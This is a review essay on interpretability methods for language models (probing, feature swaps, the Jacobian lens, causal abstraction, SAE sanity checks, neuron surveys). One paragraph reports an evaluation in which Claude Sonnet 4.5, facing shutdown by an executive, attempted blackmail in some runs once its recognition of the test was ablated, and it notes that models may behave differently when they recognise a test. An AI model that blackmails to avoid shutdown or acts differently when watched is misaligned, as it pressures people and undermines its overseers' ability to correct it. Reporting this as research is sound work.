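Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used ablation to test whether a model needs the information that probes detect. They studied BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the directions it relied on from BERT's activations. They repeated this on what remained until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the resulting activations to BERT's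 word-prediction layer. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, an easy task here because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
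| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the starts of phrases from BERT's activations with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers.

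The evidence is strong for parts of speech, where removing random directions lowered accuracy by only about 4 points. To check that they hadn't destroyed other information, Elazar and colleagues gave the part-of-speech labels back to the model and retrained its prediction layer, and accuracy recovered fully. The evidence is much weaker for grammatical relations, which they also count as important. Removing these took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which leaves little information of any kind. When the words to be predicted were hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions.

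Even a clean result of this kind shows only that the model needs something in the removed directions, not what the model does with it.

### Swapping an intermediate step

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first build a replacement model, using a method that *Circuit Tracing* describes in detail. In this model, a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP blocks and approximates their output with 30 million sparsely active features. The researchers then graph which features influenced which others on a given prompt, and group related features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they test its predictions on the original.

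For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas group in Claude, the Texas group weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promoted capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

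This comes closer to meeting Millikan's standard than showing that the feature fires, however often it does. Unlike the amnesiac professor Zak's recurring state, the state that arose when Claude read about Oakland gave it access, in a prompt about Dallas, to something it had learned about California in training. California served as the middle term of an inference, which is how Papineau and Shea describe re-identification.

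Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They found it on the sum 36 + 59, but it also fired in a list of academic citations, on volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998. The model was using the same arithmetic for the sum and the citation.

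Some features also meet something like Fodor's requirement that one can think of rain on a dry day. Before Claude wrote the second line of a couplet, features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", were sometimes active even though no rabbit had appeared in the text. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time, and Claude reworked the rest of the line to lead up to it.

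These results are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, alongside the route through Texas. The researchers swapped a group of features they had assembled by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that any single feature is Claude's concept of California.

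### One operation in three languages

The same study tested something close to Evans's generality constraint. Claude completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers divided the computation into an operation (finding the opposite), an operand (small) and an output language, and changed each in turn:

- **Operation:** they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Claude gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages.
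- **Operand:** they replaced features for small size with features for heat, again from English. Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt.
- **Language:** they replaced the features that register the prompt's language, and Claude gave its answer in the new language.

The English synonym features worked in the French computation, which is good evidence that Claude has a separate state for the operation and can combine it with different operands. Observing when the features fire could not have shown this. A model might give all the right answers using one pattern for "the opposite of small in French" and another for "a synonym of small in French", without any reusable parts. In such a model, the English synonym features would play no part in the French computation.

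The study changed one part at a time, so it doesn't show whether Claude would produce a synonym of "hot" if both the operation and the operand changed. The synonym swap also needed an unusually strong injection. The researchers injected the features at six times their strength in the original synonym prompt, and the answer changed only when the injection reached about four times that strength. The three languages share much of the computation, but not all of it. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

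### The Jacobian lens

Lindsey and colleagues had to find and label features separately for each prompt. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a quicker way to find states that a model can use flexibly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for states that dispose a model to say a particular word, either now or later. Anthropic explains the idea by comparing these states to conscious thoughts, which people can usually describe if asked.

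They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives. For each layer, it works like this:

1. Calculate how a tiny change in a token's activation at that layer would alter the final layer's activation, both at that token and at every later one.
2. Average the results over many positions in a thousand prompts. This gives a table, J, that converts a change at the chosen layer into its typical effect on the final layer.
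3. Multiply J by W, the model's own table for turning final activations into scores for words.

Leaving out a rescaling step, an activation h then has these scores:

word scores = W J h

Each row of WJ is a direction for one word. The projection of the activation onto the "spider" direction measures how much the activation increases the model's tendency to say "spider" in typical contexts. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, such as a sentence in which the thought of a spider leads to the word "eight".

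The experiments mostly indicate that a direction defined by its effect on words does more than promote those words. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions, so that strengths of 3 and 0.2, for example, would become 0.2 and 3. They left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, not to "ant".

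Across 50 prompts with an unspoken step like this, the swap made the correct new answer the model's top answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping spider for ant took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping 8 for 6. This suggests that the spider swap doesn't work just because the spider direction contains a little of the answer "8". If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

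To test whether many computations can use the same state, the team made the same swap, France for China, in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model gave China's capital, language and continent instead. This fits Evans's requirement that one subject combine with several predicates. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, mainly because the original word was often only weakly present before the swap. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

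### Present but unused

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model passages in Spanish with various tasks and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, but the swap had very different effects:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
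| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Eight passages gave nearly the same pattern. The swap shows that the model was relying on something other than "Spanish" to choose Spanish words, though a researcher who saw "Spanish" active while the model continued the passage might conclude that the model was using it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, interprets this to mean that the model has two routes for using one fact, and that the intervention disturbs only the one for report and flexible reasoning.

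In another test, the length of a line appeared in the lens only when the model needed it to answer a question. When the model continued a text, it could break lines at about the right width with no numbers visible in the lens, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. But when the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same change turned the answer from 46 into 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the change turned the answer from "F" into "S".

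Whether the model uses a feature therefore depends on the task, which is consistent with the weaker version of Millikan's view. By Millikan's standard, the state that controls the line breaks is more like a reflex, and the state that appears when someone asks a question is more like a concept.

The study also tested concept vectors built from examples. For each concept, the team averaged the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about" the concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping along it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time. Swapping along the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance, did so 5% of the time. So most of what such a vector captures is irrelevant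 to what the model can report, though it may matter for something else.

In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 discovers compromising information about an executive who is about to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After an ablation removed the directions for about thirty such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. So the model had been using its recognition of the test, although it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs without it. An overseer might care because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would otherwise.

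The lens has one direction for each token, so it has no single entry for "prompt injection" and shows "prompt" and "injection" separately. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them, so it doesn't solve the binding problem that Chalmers raised. Some of its readouts make no sense, and it detects almost nothing in the first third of the layers, perhaps because it can't decode what is there. The study's title raises a further question, which the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) take up in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* A state could meet every requirement for a concept whatever the answer.

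### Input role and output role

A feature's input role is what makes it fire, and its output role is its effect on later layers. The label of an SAE feature usually describes only the input role, because it is based on the texts that activate the feature. The Jacobian lens starts from the output role. For a feature to be a concept on Fodor's account, the two roles should match, so that the feature California activates also leads the model to Sacramento.

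A feature for an emotion could have an input role without an output role, or the reverse. It might fire when the model reads about a desperate character but have no influence on the model's behavior, or it might push the model towards desperate measures but not fire when the model reads about such a character. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Sofroniew and colleagues, examines both the presence and the function of such concepts. In a commentary, Stanford's Luo Lab interprets the experiments as suggesting that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models. Monitoring relies mainly on the input role and intervention on the output role, so evidence for one role is not enough to establish the other.

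A feature that fires reliably on a concept may have little effect on the model's output, which caused some confusion about how good SAEs are. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues for steering models towards a given concept, found that simple baselines did better than SAEs. Arad and colleagues replied the same year that this was partly due to which features people chose. Choosing features by their effect on outputs closed much of the gap.

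In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label features. On *AxBench*, their SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a standard way of training a small addition to a model's weights. Features chosen only for their interpretability were also surprisingly good at causing what their labels described. The two roles may therefore coincide more often than the first results implied, at least for carefully labelled features.

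A steering benchmark tests concepts indirectly. It scores how well a change to the activations moves the output in the right direction, and a method that learns from examples can find an effective change that the model never makes on its own. A feature the model does use could also steer badly because the model normally uses it together with others.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for stating exactly what a swap should show. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, says which part of the network's state corresponds to each of its variables, and checks whether changing that part has the effect that changing the variable would have. For the Dallas prompt:

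state = the state that contains the city

answer = the capital of the state

To test the variable "state", the researcher runs the network on a source prompt about Oakland and stores the part of the activation that supposedly holds the state. The researcher then runs the network on the base prompt about Dallas, replacing the same part of the activation with the stored one. The algorithm predicts the output "Sacramento" after this swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

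The researcher still has to find the right part of the activation. A common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction or subspace until swapping along it gives the predicted answers. The method is powerful, but training can find a direction that makes the swap succeed for the wrong reason.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Suppose that a component's activation has two numbers. The first differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second would change the output if it moved, but it is the same for both prompts:

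Source: (2, 0)

Base: (−2, 0)

Output = the second number

Copying the whole activation from source to base gives (2, 0), and the output stays at 0. This component plainly doesn't tell the model which prompt it is reading. Now swap only along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The source's projection is √2 and the base's is −√2, so the swap adds 2√2 times the direction to the base:

(−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)

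The output jumps to 2 because swapping along the diagonal copies the difference between the prompts from a number that doesn't affect the model's output to one that is normally inactive. By the usual standard, the researcher has found the variable, even though the swap created it.

Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in a real model. DAS produced a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of names in a sentence, although earlier work had shown that the layer contributed very little to the task. A direction they found in the residual stream encoded the same information and held up under further tests, so the method can succeed. The illusion may also explain some puzzles about editing facts, since an edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can work at a layer whether or not the model stores the fact there. Wu and colleagues have disputed the claim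 that the pathways behind the illusion are dormant.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a more general check: compare every learned swap with copying the whole state. They prove that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have the opposite effect. In the example, the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, shifts the output by −2, which cancels the first diagonal's shift of 2.

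On one benchmark, distributed alignment search (DAS) typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state, and researchers had taken this as a sign that DAS isolated concepts better. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding stronger effects. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of switching the whole input, the excess at the last state before the output largely disappeared across fourteen models. They also cite work by Grant and colleagues showing that interventions can push activations outside their normal range and open hidden pathways. Clamping a feature at ten times its maximum, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, clearly risks this.

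### When every algorithm fits

DAS looks for straight directions. More flexible maps between activations and variables could also capture curved or tangled representations, if networks have them, but with no limit on the map the test becomes uninformative. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a map can match any algorithm to any network.

A network that has learned no geography still has different activations for Dallas and Oakland, so a flexible enough map can attach "Texas" to one and "California" to the other, like a lookup table. To carry out the swap, the map has to turn "Dallas, but with California as the state" back into an activation, and it can use any activation that happens to make the network print "Sacramento". The swap then succeeds every time, but the map supplies all the geographic knowledge. In one experiment by Sutter and colleagues,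 such maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights.

Hewitt and Liang found the same difficulty with powerful probes, and intervening on the model does not remove it. Restricting the map to straight directions helps, but it assumes a version of the linear representation hypothesis, which the test was supposed to help examine. The restriction also does not fully solve the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that even a linear map sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy, and so may have learned part of the task.

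The California swap is less open to this objection because nobody trained a map to produce "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues took the features from a different prompt and fixed the labels and groups before measuring the swap's effect. They chose the strength of the intervention and grouped the features by judgement, but neither choice could easily have produced "Sacramento".

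## Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model, so researchers who think they have found a concept have nothing to check it against. They can, however, try their test on cases where they know the answer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a test for learned concepts should find none there. Researchers can also build data from concepts they chose and see whether the test finds them.

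### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper describes a similar test, which ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe could predict this to some extent. The usual statistical correction would remove the correlations. The probe can succeed because "awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations even in a random network. To show that training gave a network some piece of information, a researcher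 therefore has to show that a probe does better on the trained network than on a random one, as well as better than chance.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained SAEs on the ordinary model and on four altered versions of it:

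- the model as it was before training, with its initial random weights
- a model with new random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained vectors for each token left in place
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token every time it occurs

A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE. It then used each label to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the version with random inputs scored close to chance. The SAEs' reconstructions were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random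 one.

The examples help to explain the scores. In the largest model before training, one feature fired on "papers" in texts about abrasive papers, proofreading services and the papers a driver has to carry. Its label mentions academic papers and court documents. In a re-randomised model, another feature fired on "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and the name Hans Christian Andersen. These features recognise a repeated token whatever it means. The network needs no training for this, because it receives the same vector each time it reads "papers" and its random weights turn that vector into similar activations. Replacing the token's vector with new random noise at each occurrence destroys both this consistency and the high label scores.

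Heap and colleagues offer two explanations of why SAEs find so much in a random network. The first is that the input already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose that the input x is a sum of a few directions from a table D, with strengths z that are mostly zero. Multiplying by random weights W changes the directions but leaves the strengths alone:

x = D z

W x = (W D) z

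An SAE could then recover z from the random network's activations. It would be finding something real, but that was already in the text before the network processed it. The second explanation is that random layers create or sharpen sparse structure. In a toy experiment, the outputs of a small random network looked fairly sparse whether or not its inputs were. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more.

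One measure did separate trained from random networks. For each feature, they took its strongest examples and calculated how its activation was divided among different tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the first token's share of the total, and so on. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on four different tokens has 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because features in the version with random inputs had it too, and no label fitted them. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels.

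The problem may be worse for text than for other data. Heap and colleagues cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A word like "serendipitous" is rare in text and already has a meaning, so a sparse method can pick it out of the input. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any one move.

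### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE. In one baseline they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. In a third, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. These are the results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B:

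| SAE | Variance explained | Probe using one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A probe that guessed would score 0.5. In the causal editing test, researchers might copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the one fact and how well it preserves the others.

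In Korznikov and colleagues' own statistical tests, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probes and 20 of 30 for causal editing, so their claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. But the advantages are small given how much randomness the baseline dictionaries contain, and a benchmark score of 0.72 looks much less impressive when random directions score 0.69.

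The decoder that stays near its random values can still learn. A direction of length one with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its encoder is also free to learn, which matters for labels because they describe when a feature fires. The nearly random decoder had an average label score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, but with a random encoder only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Good labels therefore seem to depend on what the encoder learns. The probe and editing scores are harder to explain by learning. When the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits similarity to the learned direction to 0.31, those scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68.

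An edit that doesn't change the target fact can still get about half the maximum score on the editing test if it leaves every other fact intact. On Llama 3 8B, one SAE with a random decoder explained none of the variance, and its probe did no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

### Planting the features

An SAE's label can be wrong without anyone knowing, but artificial activations come with an answer key. Korznikov and colleagues built some from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity, and then checked how many of the planted directions each one had found:

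| SAE design | All features equally common | Some features much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

BatchTopK applies the TopK limit across a batch of inputs instead of to each one. When the features were equally common, it matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8, yet it still explained about 67% of the variance. In the other setting, features occurred anywhere from about once in 16 samples to about once in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in real SAEs. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance there, almost entirely with the most common features. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a rare concept.

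Real concepts also depend on one another. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranged most of them in trees, so that a feature like "golden retriever" could occur only with one like "dog". They also made some features tend to occur together. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 features because they assume that SAEs for language models are always too small to capture everything the model represents. The best SAE design detected its planted features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. So the information was present in a simple linear form, but the SAEs failed to separate it cleanly.

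Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction of the designs tested but recovered the planted features poorly. It chooses its active features one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the planted features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved but the features it learned got worse. They conclude that it was fitting accidental overlaps between the planted features' directions.

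Researchers can also use planted features to test the benchmarks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built a perfect SAE directly from the planted features and scored it alongside 35 trained ones. One of the benchmarks starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on examples in which every doctor is male. Researchers then ablate the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. When the test ablated 500 features instead of 10, better SAEs tended to score worse.

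Probes that use a few SAE features did much better as a benchmark, and their scores mostly rose with the SAE's true quality. But they were often too easy. Probes using 16 features detected a single planted feature with over 99% accuracy on almost every SAE, including SAEs whose features had an average similarity of only 0.56 to the planted ones. Chanin couldn't check label scores or causal editing this way, because a planted direction has no meaning to put into words and there is no language model to edit. A check on label scores would have been useful because they are the scores an untrained network can most easily obtain.

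### Fodor's conditions as tests

Lovering and Pavlick built pictures from chosen concepts and trained real networks on them. The pictures showed simple shapes that varied in layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and stroke (clean or fuzzy). These eight basic concepts combine into 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, each with an invented name and 1,000 training images. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges.

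Lovering and Pavlick tested five image networks. They used three that had already been trained on large collections of photographs, without changing them, and trained the other two from random weights on only the new images. For each network, a linear classifier on the final activations predicted the class, and linear probes detected the basic concepts.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
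| Grounded | The class name changes correctly when one visual property changes and everything else stays the same | Passed, with about 98% accuracy |
| Token of a type | A probe for "vertical" works on classes it has never seen | Passed, though less well when the probe had seen few classes |
| Modular | Removing layout leaves shape and stroke detectable | Mostly passed |
| Causal | Removing layout leaves the classifier guessing about layout, but not about shape or stroke | Failed by all five networks |

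The networks did well on the grounding test partly because the classes differed only in the intended ways. In a harder version, Lovering and Pavlick gave each class its own colour in 99% of the training images, so a network that had learned "red" instead of "dax" would have looked just as good on those images. They then tested the networks on other colours. The networks that had learned from photographs still named about 75% of the images correctly, against 5.6% for guessing, and the other two networks did worse.

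For the second test, the researchers sometimes trained a probe on a single class for each concept, so its only examples of "vertical" had ovals and clean edges. The probe was then right about 75% of the time on unseen classes. A probe trained on 15 of the 18 classes did better on the remaining three. This could mean that a network represents "vertical" in much the same way in every class, but that a probe must be trained on varied examples to detect it. When the researchers used these single-class probes to remove a concept, they also sometimes damaged other concepts, which would make it harder for the network to reuse a concept in new combinations.

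To remove a concept, they used the technique that Elazar and colleagues had applied to BERT, which finds a direction that separates examples of the concept and deletes it. After they deleted a direction for layout, the probes could no longer detect layout, but the classifier still got it right far more often than chance. A simple case shows how both can happen. Suppose that the network records layout in two numbers:

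Horizontal: (1, 1)

Vertical: (−1, −1)

If the probe relies on the first number and the classifier on the second, setting the first to zero gives (0, 1) and (0, −1). The probe then performs at chance, while the classifier works as before. The network passes the modularity test but fails the causal one, even though it has a valid state for layout.

Most of the published results come from deleting only one direction. Deleting more made the classifier worse at every concept, including the ones it should have kept. Lovering and Pavlick therefore couldn't tell whether the networks lacked the right structure or the technique had failed to remove the right thing. They also suggest that a network might represent "dax" as a single unit that the classifier uses directly, in which case the parts might still have contributed in earlier layers. The networks recognised the parts before the whole, and at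 about the accuracy one would expect if they built the whole from the parts. But on individual images, the probes and the classifier made different mistakes until the last layer. This is inconclusive because both may have been guessing.

The study's linear probes are still standard, but its deletion technique is the most dated part. Lovering and Pavlick pointed to newer methods that can make nonlinear changes, including work by Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Swapping one concept for another, as more recent intervention studies do, would also be a better test. If a researcher replaced "horizontal" with "vertical" inside a network processing an image of a dax, the classifier should output the class of vertical ovals with clean edges.

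### Passing and failing

An untrained network can pass tests for the presence of a feature more easily than tests for its use. A probe can read the network's activations, and an SAE can find features in them that have good labels or that fire on the same word in many contexts. The network might also pass Lovering and Pavlick's tests for types and modularity, which depend on probes, though none of the five networks they tested was untrained. It could not do what Claude did in the Dallas experiment, because it has no knowledge of state capitals for a swap to redirect, unless the swap used a map flexible enough to supply the answer itself.

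The absence of a matching SAE feature is poor evidence that a model lacks a concept, and so is a failed ablation. An SAE can miss a planted feature because the feature is rare. When Gerasimov and colleagues planted features that shared a low-dimensional subspace, SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. A state that does represent layout can fail a causal test if the researcher deletes the wrong copy of it.

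### From planted features to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a lower bound on difficulty. The planted features are linear directions, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. Several of their results also match what researchers have seen in language models. For example, ordinary probes beat SAE features, and Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing tasks despite poor reconstructions.

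The argument is reasonable for designs that fail across many kinds of planted data, but a given planted test may not be easier than a language model. Nobody knows how many features a model has, how rare they are or how much they overlap, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess. When Korznikov and colleagues changed only how often the features occurred, TopK's recovery rate fell from 99.9% to 43%. So the 7–9% figure doesn't estimate the share of a language model's concepts that an SAE finds.

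Even the ranking of SAE designs is uncertain. On the *SynthSAEBench* data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues, using their own training settings and a slightly different measure, found that Matryoshka SAEs did worse than both. TopK's clear advantage on artificial data also did not carry over to Gemma, where partly random versions performed almost as well as the fully trained version.

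Researchers can get closer to the real case by training a language model to have a known quirk and then looking for signs of it inside the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) does this with several models, including a small one from Google, and compares SAE features before and after the extra training. It mainly warns that the training method strongly affects how interpretable such a model is. As with sycophancy, a feature that correlates with the quirk need not be a concept of it.

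## Surveys of whole models: how many concepts a unit carries

Researchers know how many features they plant in artificial data, but nobody knows how many a language model has. In late 2026, several groups tried a related count by surveying the neurons of large models to see how many different jobs each neuron does. Neurons suit such a survey because they are part of the model itself, whereas SAE features have to be found by training and might differ with another seed. But counting jobs requires a rule for when two responses are the same job, and the surveys use different rules.

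### Why researchers had given up on neurons

Earlier attempts to interpret neurons one at a time had gone badly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small language model scored 0 out of 14 on their scale, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half the variance in activity for only 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons. Many researchers blamed superposition and turned to SAEs.

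Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, however. Suppose that a network has two neurons and represents two features with these directions:

*blue*: (0.71, 0.71)

*square*: (0.71, −0.71)

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the network has only two features in two dimensions, at right angles, so they don't overlap. A neuron might also respond to several things because those things share a property researchers have missed, and Cammarata now thinks this is the usual explanation.

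### Neurons that grow

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish the view he now rejects. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he also now thinks the famous neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to a V shape that both contain.

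His evidence from retrained networks is stronger. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he trained a version with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, he found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is evidence against the idea that networks mix unrelated things when they run out of neurons, since the small versions should then have done so.

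For language models, Cammarata describes a pattern he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron responds to a wider range of things as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each response developed from the one before, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call them unrelated.

### Counting poles instead of neurons

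In October 2026, Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many recent models compute two weighted sums of the input, x, and multiply them after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

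activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first sum works roughly like a gate. If the first sum is 3, SiLU turns it into about 2.86. Multiplying that by a second sum of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and a second sum of −2 gives about −5.7. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector, w, and adds the result to the residual stream. It therefore adds about 5.7w or −5.7w, and these push the model's output in opposite directions.

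Counting poles makes the units look simpler than counting neurons would. A neuron whose activation is positive for Colorado and negative for invoices responds to two things, one at each pole. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of responding mainly to one thing, both poles would do so in only 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would still respond to two different things.

Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% depends on other choices. Including weaker activations adds related jobs. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and one for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats. The count also changes if closely related idioms in two languages are treated as one. Some errors come from the tools. The software had analyzed only the text before each activation, so the *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until he noticed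 that it was often active just before the word "boat". In small samples of strong activations that he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against treating any of these figures as precise.

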